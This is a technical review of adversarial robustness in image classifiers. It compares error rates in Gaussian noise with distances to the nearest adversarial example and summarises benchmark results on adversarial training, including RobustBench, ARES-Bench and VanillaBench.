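An mCE condenses 75 measurements into one number, so it doesn't show how accuracy changes with severity. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports the accuracy of an ordinarily trained Inception v3 network at each severity. Under reduced contrast, accuracy averaged 45% but fell from 68% at the lowest severity to 10% at the highest. Under fog, it fell only from 67% to 51%. The severity levels also have no common unit, so a tester cannot convert an mCE into a tolerated σ.

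Image compression also affects measured accuracy. ImageNet-C is distributed as JPEG files, and the compression alters the noise slightly, though people can hardly see the difference. Ford and colleagues tested the same Inception design after training it on Gaussian noise. The network was 57% accurate on images with the strongest Gaussian noise added in memory, but only 10% accurate on the published JPEG versions. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, training with noise had raised accuracy by 27 percentage points on the in-memory images and by less than 4 on the JPEG files.

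### From an error rate to a distance

For a linear classifier, the error rate in Gaussian noise determines the minimum distance exactly. Take an image with a positive score s(x) = w·x + b, which the classifier labels correctly. Noise δ changes the score by w·δ, a weighted sum of independent normal variables, which is itself normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. The classifier makes an error when this change is below −s(x). The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is d = s(x)/‖w‖, so the probability of an error is

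μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Geometrically, the misclassified inputs fill a half-space, the region on the far side of a flat boundary, and only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters.

Solving for the distance gives d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, a classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has its nearest error at a distance of 0.23. This distance does not depend on the number of pixel values, but the typical length of the noise grows with that number. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the original, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the error.

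The cat image from the earlier sections has an ℓ2 distance of 0.90. Noise with σ = 0.1 would cause an error about once in 10¹⁹ tries. The error rate reaches 1% only at σ = 0.39, when the noise has an ℓ2 norm of 21.5 and the image is badly degraded.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives explicit constants for the √n gap between random and worst-case perturbations of linear classifiers. If a tester lengthens random perturbations until 1% of them change the label, the average length is between 0.31√n and 1.07√n times the average minimum distance, by the paper's theorem. The half-space formula gives 0.43√n times.

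Noise and attack curves can rank two networks differently even when every boundary is flat. Models A and B from the ten-image example had robust accuracies of 50% and 80% at a budget of 0.25. If their boundaries are flat and the images they misclassify stay misclassified, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 leaves A with about 86% accuracy and B with 80%. At σ = 0.3, A has about 75% and B about 68%. Noise rarely pushes A's images at distances of 0.1 and 0.2 across a boundary, whereas an attacker with a budget of 0.25 always can. B's lower clean accuracy hurts it at every noise strength.

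### Tests on trained networks

The boundaries of deep networks are curved, so whether the formula applies to them has to be tested. For each image, Ford and colleagues found the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. If the boundary is flat, the distance to that error should be 2.33 times σ.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, training on Gaussian noise and adversarial training, and two ImageNet networks, one trained ordinarily and one on noise. Most results lay close to the line expected for a flat decision boundary. Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise and adversarial training had more effect on the distance. The adversarially trained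 network was furthest from the line, and its errors were farther away than expected from its error rate in noise. PGD, the attack used to estimate these distances, can only overestimate them, so it may account for part of that difference.

One of their examples also shows how the formula can mislead. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula estimates the distance to that class's boundary as 0.246, and an attack aimed at the same class found an error reasonably close to that, at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class gives only the distance to that class, so a tester who wants the minimum distance has to count errors of every kind.

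Geometry gives a rough idea of how flat a boundary has to be. Random noise large enough to reach a flat boundary at distance d typically also moves the input about √n times as far parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about nd²/(2R), which is small compared with d only if R is much larger than nd/2. The theorem for nonlinear classifiers by Fawzi and colleagues requires a radius of at least 5n times the distance, or more than 15,000 times for CIFAR-10. This condition is sufficient, and the relationship may hold approximately for boundaries that violate it.

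Their experiments support the square-root law for attackers who search a random subspace. In four networks, the measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. The smallest subspaces in these averages had 1% of the image's dimensions, or about 31 for CIFAR-10. An attacker who can search 31 dimensions still has far more choice than one limited to a single random direction, so these tests do not establish how well the law describes pure noise.

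### A bound that needs no flat boundary

Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that holds for error regions of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let μ be the share of an image's noisy copies that a network misclassifies, and suppose it is below one half. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of

−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

from some error. The expression is the same as for the half-space, because a half-space is the best case. Among all error regions that contain 1% of the noisy copies, it is the one that keeps the median copy farthest away.

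Under the bound, the median noisy copy at σ = 0.1 can be more than 0.5 away from any error only if the network misclassifies fewer than about 3 in 10 million copies. Ford and colleagues estimated the median distance for five networks by running 200 steps of PGD on each of 1,000 noisy copies per image, and the distances were already close to the bound. A network this close to the bound cannot become much more robust on noisy images without also misclassifying fewer of them, and adversarial training had reduced those errors.

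The theorem limits the distance from a typical noisy image to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean image. For example, a network could classify every input within 5.71 of a clean CIFAR-10 image correctly and every input beyond that wrongly. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies are about 5.54 from the clean image, and roughly 1% are more than 5.71 away and so are errors. A typical noisy copy is 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean image is 5.71 from one. Conversely, a needle-shaped error region could almost touch the clean image yet contain very few noisy copies. To draw a conclusion about attacks on clean images, a tester therefore has to make an assumption about the shape of the error region, such as the flat boundary.

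The inference can fail for real networks too. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits despite ℓ∞ attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it was 78% accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 97% for an ordinarily trained network. When noise turned a fifth of the pixels black, it was 28% accurate, compared with 81% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't protect against large ones.

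### Large noise that rarely fools a network

Ford and colleagues started from noise strong enough to cause errors and looked for errors nearby. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Oliver Sutton and colleagues instead attacked each image first, then checked whether random perturbations several times larger than the adversarial ones would also fool the network.

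Their attack computed the gradient of the loss once, at the original image, and tried perturbations of 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5 in that direction. For each image on which the attack fooled the network, they drew 2,000 random perturbations uniformly from a ball whose radius was a multiple of the length of the shortest successful attack. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so nearly every draw was almost as long as the radius. An image counted as vulnerable to noise if at least one of the 2,000 draws changed the network's label for it.

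On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of the images that an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had classified correctly. Random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's caused errors on only 2.5% of the images on which the attack had succeeded. For the older VGG-19, the figures were 97.1% and 1.4%. Random perturbations one, two and five times as long as the attack's caused practically no errors.

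For CIFAR-10, Sutton and colleagues trained a separate small network to distinguish each pair of classes. Across nine of these pairs, the attack succeeded on a median of 90.0% of the correctly classified test images. Random perturbations fooled the networks on 0.17% of the vulnerable images at twice the length of the attack perturbation, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. The noise at ten times was severe. On one picture of a cat, it was equivalent to Gaussian noise with σ of about 0.35 and changed some pixel values by more than the whole brightness range.

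These results may seem to conflict with those of Ford and colleagues, who found that errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples go together. A flat boundary accounts for both. If it is at distance d and the noise has length kd, the part of the noise that points at the boundary has a standard deviation of about kd/√n. The chance that a single draw crosses the boundary is therefore about

Φ(−√n/k).

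For the error rate to reach 1%, the noise has to be 24 times as long as the attack for CIFAR-10 images and 167 times as long for 224-by-224 ImageNet images. Ford and colleagues adjusted σ until they reached that error rate. Sutton and colleagues stopped at ten times the attack's length, which is well short of what is needed on CIFAR-10 and even further short on ImageNet. The lower multiple needed on CIFAR-10 also explains why noise of the same relative length fooled the CIFAR-10 networks more often.

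The gap depends on images staying some distance from the boundary as the number of dimensions, n, grows. Sutton and colleagues analyzed an artificial problem in which the two classes are halves of a ball that touch along their flat faces. The typical distance from a point to the flat face shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the part of the noise directed at the boundary. The chance of an error therefore stays roughly constant as n grows, and random tests can find the weakness.

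### Why noise caused more errors than a flat boundary predicts

Assuming a flat boundary explains the direction of the results, but not their size. The table compares the observed failures with the share of images that should be misclassified in at least one of 2,000 noise draws if every boundary were flat and every attack had found the true minimum distance. These predictions are new calculations and appear in neither paper.

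| Data and network | Noise length relative to attack | Predicted share fooled | Observed share fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class pairs | 2 times | below 10⁻²⁰% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10, class pairs | 5 times | below 10⁻²⁰% | 2.57% |
| CIFAR-10, class pairs | 10 times | 0.003% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10 times | below 10⁻²⁰% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 10 times | below 10⁻²⁰% | 1.4% |

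The discrepancy is enormous, but probabilities this far out in the tail of a normal distribution are extremely sensitive to the distance to the nearest error. Suppose that distance, for a CIFAR-10 image, is really 61% of what the attack recorded. The chance that one draw at ten times the recorded length causes an error then rises from about 1 in 70 million to about 1 in 2,900. With 2,000 draws, there is an even chance of at least one error. An overestimate of the distance that would look small on a plot like that of Ford and colleagues is therefore enough to explain the CIFAR-10 figure.

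The attack very likely overestimated distances, since it searched in only one direction. The study's data contain direct evidence of this, because random perturbations no longer than the successful attack fooled up to 0.26% of the vulnerable test images in some CIFAR-10 pairs, and 1.84% in one pair of German traffic signs. If the recorded lengths had been true minimum distances, no shorter perturbation could have caused an error.

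For ImageNet, this explanation requires a much larger mistake by the attack. For noise to have an even chance of fooling the network on an image, the network would have to make an error at about 9% of the recorded distance. Noise fooled it on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images, so the attack need not have been that far off in general. The spacing of the tested lengths, about 0.02, may have contributed, since an image only 0.002 from the boundary would have a recorded distance of at least 0.02, ten times too large.

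Curvature could produce the same excess without any error in the attack. If the boundary bends around the image, noise that moves the image far sideways also brings it closer to the boundary. If the boundary bends equally in every direction, a radius of curvature about 130 times the minimum distance would give noise ten times as long as the attack an even chance of fooling the network on a CIFAR-10 image. For ImageNet, the radius would be about 55 times the minimum distance. Such boundaries would look almost flat at the scale of the attack. Real boundaries may bend towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and these effects would partly cancel out.

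Having many wrong classes makes little difference. Even if 999 flat boundaries surrounded an ImageNet picture, all at the minimum distance, they would multiply the predicted chance of an error by at most 999, and it would still be negligible. The published figures are not enough to tell whether the excess errors come from overestimated distances or from curved boundaries. A tester could find out by repeating the experiment with a stronger attack, because any excess due to overestimated distances should then shrink.

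### What a flat noise curve supports

If accuracy barely falls as σ rises, the network tolerates Gaussian noise up to the strengths in the test. That tolerance can disappear with even a modest change in the type of corruption. Ford and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 network on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 raised its accuracy under shot noise from 59% to 92%, but lowered its accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 86% to 19%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on that corruption, to 55%.

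A tester can also use a flat noise curve to estimate resistance to attack by assuming that the decision boundary is flat. If a network makes no mistakes on 2,000 noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its error rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, and a flat boundary would have to be at least 0.30 away from the image. This is less than the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Reaching 0.5 at the same σ would require about 10 million copies without a mistake. Raising σ to 0.17 would reduce that number to 2,000, but the boundary would then have to be flat over a wider area. Randomized smoothing uses the same formula to prove robustness, but the proof applies to a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies, not to the original network.

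Noise tests can still help identify defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues measured the accuracy in Gaussian noise of several published ImageNet defences that had seemed to work only because of gradient masking. None did better than an undefended network. They argue that if a defence doesn't improve accuracy in noise, its developer should suspect that any claimed improvement against attacks is not real. The digit classifier that resisted small ℓ∞ changes but did badly in noise is an exception, so a lack of improvement in noise is a reason to test a defence further but doesn't prove that it fails.

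Passing a noise test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a network can become more stable under noise and still be vulnerable to attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken with stronger attacks. On a set of mildly altered images, including noisy ones, a network with this defence changed its predictions 41% less often than the same network without it.

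Results for training on noise are similarly mixed. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attacks. Sutton and colleagues found little benefit on CIFAR-10, and their strongest noise cut test accuracy at telling aeroplanes from cars from 96% to 84%. With their weakest noise, the average length of a successful attack fell for all nine class pairs they reported. Training on noise may have shortened these attacks without moving the boundaries closer, by making the gradient a better guide to the nearest error. An attack that searches in only one direction would then come closer to the true minimum distance.

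## Accuracy under attack, with and without adversarial training

Adversarial training greatly improves a network's accuracy under attack, even with the same architecture. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench, an ordinarily trained WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers, classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network with that architecture classifies 92.16% of clean images correctly and 67.73% under the same attack. It was also trained on 20 million synthetic images, but they explain only part of the difference, since a slightly deeper network trained by the original method of Mądry and colleagues, without extra images, reaches 44.04% under attack.

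These results give only two points on each curve, so they don't show where between 0 and 8/255 the ordinary network's accuracy falls from 95% to zero.

### Where ordinary curves reach zero

On CIFAR-10, accuracy drops mostly within the first few brightness steps. The small, ordinarily trained network that Risse and colleagues tested had 40% accuracy at 1/255 and 1% at 4/255. Under ℓ2 attacks, accuracy is near zero at a budget of 0.25, half the standard. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with seven architectures to find out whether robust networks resemble one another. The ordinarily trained ones had 81% to 94% accuracy on clean images but only 0.02% to 2.84% at that budget.

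The same ℓ2 budget of 0.25 left seven ordinary ImageNet networks with 11% to 33% accuracy. They are not necessarily more robust than the CIFAR-10 networks, because the same budget is a weaker attack on a larger image. Spread evenly, it changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.15/255, but each of the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image by only about 0.16/255.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the accuracy of ordinary ImageNet networks also collapses at small budgets. The networks that Cubuk and colleagues studied lost 10 to 25 points at a budget of only 0.2/255. If a network with 76% clean accuracy kept losing accuracy at that rate, it would reach zero between about 0.6/255 and 1.5/255. Real accuracy curves flatten towards the bottom, so they reach zero somewhat later, but probably well before the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255.

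Accuracy at a standard budget such as 8/255 doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls at smaller budgets. An ordinary network with a typical minimum distance of 0.5/255 and another with 2/255 would both score about 0% at 8/255, even though fooling the second would typically take a perturbation four times as large. RobustBench also lists four networks whose developers tried to make them robust, but whose accuracy at 8/255 is between 0% and 1.35%. At that budget they are almost indistinguishable from an ordinary network, regardless of their accuracy at smaller budgets.

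The differences become visible at smaller budgets. Among the ordinary ImageNet networks that Klabunde and colleagues tested, VGG-16 had 73.7% clean accuracy and 10.9% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.25. ResNet-18 had lower clean accuracy, 69.8%, but higher accuracy under attack, 20.3%. The most robust, a Wide ResNet-50-4, had 32.7% under attack, three times as much as VGG-16. So clean accuracy does not determine incidental robustness, and differences in robustness can't be measured at a budget where every ordinary network fails.

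### The same networks with and without adversarial training

The most direct comparison of ordinary and adversarial training at a small budget uses ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. Klabunde and colleagues trained four architectures both ways, using the same procedure except for the attack. They measured perturbations in the ℓ2 norm, and their adversarial training used three PGD steps of size 2ε/3. The table shows accuracy at a budget of 0.25.

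| Architecture | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Trained at 0.25, clean | Trained at 0.25, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 45.9% | 79.3% | 73.6% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.5% | 51.4% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.3% | 57.5% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| VGG-16 | 82.5% | 41.4% | 80.0% | 74.6% |

Adversarial training at this small budget prevented most of the accuracy loss under attack and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Three of the four networks had clean accuracy within 0.3 points of the ordinary version, and VGG-16 lost 2.5 points. The ordinary networks still had accuracies between 41% and 57% under attack. A test at a larger budget would not have shown this incidental robustness.

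Two missing details limit how much we can rely on these figures. Klabunde and colleagues do not name the attack they used to measure accuracy, and a stronger one might lower every number in the attacked columns. They also state the test budget only for the ordinary networks. Presumably they tested a network trained at 0.25 with the same budget.

The number of classes seems to matter as well. The ordinary ResNet-50 kept 45.9% on ImageNet-100 but 26.0% on the full ImageNet at the same budget, although its clean accuracy was only three points lower on the full dataset. With 1,000 classes instead of 100, an image has more wrong labels nearby. Comparisons of incidental robustness across datasets therefore have to account for the task as well as the network.

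### ARES-Bench and the curves of ordinary ImageNet networks

*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) provides the largest set of complete curves for ordinary networks. Its benchmark, ARES-Bench, covers 55 ImageNet networks, both convolutional networks and transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches). The networks fall into four groups by training: ordinary supervised training on ImageNet, pre-training on ImageNet-21K (a larger collection of 14 million images), self-supervised pre-training without labels, and adversarial training.

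For each of 1,000 randomly chosen validation images, Liu and colleagues searched for the smallest ℓ∞ budget at which AutoAttack fooled the network, then built the curve from these budgets. This avoids the floor in accuracy at a standard budget, because every image contributes a value, however small.

The accuracy curves of the normally trained networks lie so close together that Liu and colleagues found little relation between a network's size and its robustness. However, several networks with high clean accuracy, including the transformers Swin-B and XCiT-L, lost accuracy faster than others as the perturbation budget grew. ViT, the original vision transformer, was the most robust to larger perturbations. The normally trained ViT also has much lower clean accuracy than a Swin-B of similar size (75.8% against 83.4%), so its curve starts lower and falls more slowly.

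Pre-training on more images had no consistent effect on robustness to attack. It made ViT and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, more robust, but made Swin less robust. The most robust network without adversarial training was a large ViT pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. By contrast, pre-training raised average accuracy on altered and unusual photographs for every architecture tested.

The results for self-supervision are mixed too. MoCo v3, which trains a network to give similar descriptions to altered copies of the same picture, made a ResNet-50 more robust to attack. For MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image, Liu and colleagues report a negative effect on ViT in their main text, especially at large budgets, but an improvement in their appendix. Both could be true at different budgets. MAE raised the clean accuracy of ViT-B from 75.8% to 83.6%, so the model could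 be more accurate at small budgets even if it is less accurate at large ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested transfer attacks between the networks. At a budget of 8/255, white-box attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero, but these weaker attacks still showed differences in robustness. ViTs were again the most robust, and images made to fool ConvNeXt networks fooled other networks most often. Transfer attacks can therefore rank ordinary networks at a standard budget, but the ranking applies only to an attacker without access to the target network.

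### How adversarial training changes the shape

Adversarial training usually lowers the left end of the curve a little and makes the rest much less steep. Klabunde and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 at four budgets, and both effects grow with the training budget. The last column is the total loss of accuracy divided by the number of 0.25 steps in the budget. This assumes that each adversarially trained network was attacked at its own training budget, which fits the steady growth in total loss from row to row.

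| Training | ℓ2 budget in the test | Clean | Attacked | Loss per 0.25 of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 79.0% | 45.9% | 33.1 points |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.25 | 0.25 | 79.3% | 73.6% | 5.7 points |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 77.2% | 68.4% | 4.4 points |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 1 | 74.3% | 60.9% | 3.4 points |
| Adversarial, ε = 3 | 3 | 69.9% | 47.5% | 1.9 points |

The network trained at ε = 3 is about as accurate under attack at ε = 3 as the ordinary network is at ε = 0.25. Adversarial training therefore let the network keep the same accuracy against perturbations about twelve times as large, but it lowered clean accuracy by nine points. The other three architectures show a similar gain, with the adversarially trained version's accuracy at ε = 3 within five points of the ordinary version's at ε = 0.25.

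The CIFAR-10 figures from the same study do not allow this comparison. For the adversarially trained DenseNet-161, accuracy under attack rises with the training budget, from 29.1% at 0.25 to 48.2% at 1. This rise suggests that all the adversarially trained networks faced the same large attack budget, since attacks matched to each network's training budget would have become stronger from one network to the next. That shared budget would be much harsher than the 0.25 used for the ordinary networks.

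Under ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, adversarial training also produces much flatter curves. Liu and colleagues trained networks with three-step PGD at 4/255 and attacked them with AutoAttack at the same budget. The attack lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 34.1% for their ResNet-50 and from 79.7% to 62.3% for their largest Swin. Measured accuracy still depends on the attack for networks like these. The ResNet-50 kept 44.5% accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and 38.7% under 100 steps of PGD.

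Changes to the training recipe can raise the whole curve. Liu and colleagues first trained a small Swin adversarially on lightly processed images, and it reached 73.9% clean accuracy and 48.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adding random image transformations and Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised these figures to 76.4% and 54.9%. The curves for different recipes were almost parallel. So although adversarial training generally lowers clean accuracy, developers can improve both clean and robust accuracy by changing other parts of the recipe.

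### Beyond the training budget and the training norm

Adversarial training penalizes only errors within its perturbation budget, so it does not directly keep accuracy high against larger perturbations. Some protection may still extend past the budget, because a network that has no decision boundary within that distance of an image may well have none a little further out. But accuracy can fall more steeply past the training budget, as Risse and colleagues observed in two of their networks.

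A larger training budget extends this protection to larger attacks but lowers accuracy on clean images and under smaller attacks. Liu and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks. Their own, trained at 4/255, had 72.4% clean accuracy and 46.7% under AutoAttack at 4/255. A published network with a larger training budget, which they give as 16/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, had 67.0% and 41.0%. Under attack at 8/255, the published network was more accurate. Each network was therefore better near its own training budget, but the two also differ in design, so training budget may not be the only cause.

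Adversarial training in one norm gives some protection against attacks in another. Liu and colleagues also attacked their ℓ∞-trained networks with AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ResNet-50 kept 56.0% accuracy and the largest Swin 74.7%, both well above their accuracy at the ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Klabunde and colleagues tested on ImageNet had 26.0% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget half as large.

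Part of this protection follows from geometry. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.5 can stay within 4/255 at every pixel value if it is spread over at least 1,016 of them, or 0.7% of the values in a 224-by-224 image. The network has already trained against perturbations of that kind. Only an attacker who concentrates the change on fewer values must exceed the ℓ∞ training budget. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is also small for an image of this size, since changing every value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. A good result at 0.5 therefore does not mean that ℓ∞ training protects against ℓ2 attacks in general.

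How well adversarial training protects against attacks not used in training also depends on the network's design. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first layer of several networks, which cuts the image into patches, with a few convolutional layers. After ℓ∞ adversarial training, this change improved robustness to ℓ∞ attacks, and improved it even more for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

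Some attacks do not fit any of these norms. An attacker can shift an image slightly sideways or recolour it, changing many pixel values by more than 8/255 without altering what the image shows. MultiRobustBench, a benchmark for CIFAR-10, includes such changes among its nine types of attack, each tested at 20 strengths. It ranks networks by both their average and worst results, so good performance in one norm is less likely to hide a weakness against other attacks.

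### Attack robustness and natural variation

Adversarial training also changes how a network handles unattacked images. Liu and colleagues tested their networks on photographs taken from unusual angles, drawings, corrupted images and other images that differ from the training data. The table shows results for a small, older convolutional network and a large, modern one. The figure for ImageNet-C is 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better in every row.

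| Test set | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ConvNeXt-L, ordinary | ConvNeXt-L, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 | 66.1 | 84.3 | 78.1 |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and angles) | 17.9 | 9.1 | 27.1 | 17.7 |
| ImageNet-V (misleading viewpoints) | 12.5 | 7.5 | 22.0 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen for difficulty) | 0.1 | 2.6 | 41.3 | 14.1 |
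| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 23.3 | 15.3 | 55.4 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and the like) | 35.4 | 40.3 | 53.5 | 59.4 |
| Stylized-ImageNet (altered textures) | 7.4 | 13.2 | 23.9 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.0 | 21.8 | 40.1 | 45.1 |

Both adversarially trained networks did worse on unusual viewpoints and common corruptions, and better on art and altered textures. This may be because they rely more on coarse shapes, which can help a network recognize a cartoon without realistic texture but not an object seen from behind. Liu and colleagues filtered fine detail out of each image and recorded the narrowest band of coarse detail that still allowed a correct classification. The average width was 32.1 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 22.8 for an adversarially trained one, and it was smaller after adversarial training for all 14 architectures they compared.

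Liu and colleagues' data support a trade-off between robustness to attack and natural robustness for most architectures, but not their claim that the trade-off is inherent. The adversarially trained ViT-B averaged 39.1% over all their test sets, compared with 35.8% for the ordinary one. The ordinary ViT-B may have been a weak baseline, though, since pre-training on more images took the same architecture to 51.9%. The averages also include three sets of fairly typical photographs, on which adversarial training lowers accuracy anyway. For ResNet-50, the average fell by 3.9 points over all the sets, but by only 1.4 over the seven unusual ones.

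The effect also depends on the dataset and the corruption. In a test by Croce and colleagues on CIFAR-10 images with severe artificial fog, an ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy and three adversarially trained ones had between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training helps when accuracy is averaged over all types of corruption in that collection.

### What adversarial training costs in clean accuracy

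Papers on adversarial training typically report a network's clean and robust accuracy without saying how accurate the same architecture would be after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that figure for 186 networks on the RobustBench leaderboards. For each one, it subtracts the published accuracy of an ordinarily trained network from the robust network's clean accuracy. The ordinary network has the same architecture where possible and a related one otherwise.

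The last column of the table is a new calculation that weighs the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training against the accuracy gained under attack. It gives the share of all images that must come from an attacker for the two networks to make equally many errors. This share is g/(g + r), where g is the gap in clean accuracy between the networks and r is the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack, assuming the ordinary network fails on every attacked image.

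| Test | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean gap to matched ordinary network | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 35% |

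CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes. On this dataset, an average robust network is worth using only if more than a third of all images are attacks at the full budget. The break-even share is much lower for the best networks, at about 4% for the two WideResNet-28-10 networks at the start of this section. The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, which is rarely true in practice. For example, one successful attack on a fraud detector may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

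The matched gaps are less precise than they appear in the table. Of the 184 networks for which Bunzel found a match, 94 are compared only with a related architecture. For example, Bunzel compares robust WideResNet-70-16 networks with an ordinary WideResNet-40-8, which is smaller. With exact matches only, the range of mean gaps narrows from 3.5–17.5 points to 4.0–14.0. The mean gap for CIFAR-100 changes most, and only ten CIFAR-100 networks have an exact match.

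Comparing networks with exactly the same architecture still does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. The reference accuracies come from different developers with different training recipes, and many robust networks were trained on extra or synthetic images that were not used for the ordinary ones. Extra images tend to improve clean accuracy, so they probably make the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training look smaller than it is. On ImageNet, where nearly all the robust networks used only the standard training set, Bunzel found a mean gap of 8.5 points. That agrees fairly well with ARES-Bench, in which adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.8 points for ResNet-50, 6.6 for Swin-B and 6.2 for ConvNeXt-L.

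The perturbation budget explains much of the variation in how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training. Klabunde and colleagues found almost no loss for three of four architectures on ImageNet-100 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, but all four lost between 7 and 16 points at a budget of 3. A developer who needs protection only from very small perturbations may therefore lose hardly any clean accuracy.

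### The best results so far

The leading results on RobustBench come from networks published in 2023 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists the same CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaders, and a month later Bunzel found no entry newer than 2024 on any of the leaderboards.

| Test | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
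| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The ImageNet figure is less reliable than the others. MeanSparse is a component added to an already adversarially trained network, and it can make robustness look higher than it is. On CIFAR-10, a network with MeanSparse had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first. An attack adapted to the component reduced that to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy similarly fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. The 62.12% on ImageNet was measured with AutoAttack alone, so it may also be two or three points too high.

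Since 2018, the record accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has risen by almost 30 points from 44.04%, the score of the network trained by the original method. Much of the rise depends on extra data. The leading entry trained on 300 million synthetic images, while the best entry without extra photographs or synthetic images reaches 58.09%. The gap between the record and 100% overstates how much a better network could gain, because some images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their original label.

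### A declared threat and no threat at all

The developer of an adversarially trained network chooses a norm and a budget, trains the network against attacks within them, and can then test whether it meets that specification. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues test each network against the threat used in its training, and they criticise an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, for not doing so. A robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 therefore measures how well a network resists the attacks it was trained to resist, rather than its robustness in general. A low score against recoloured images would not mean that the training had failed.

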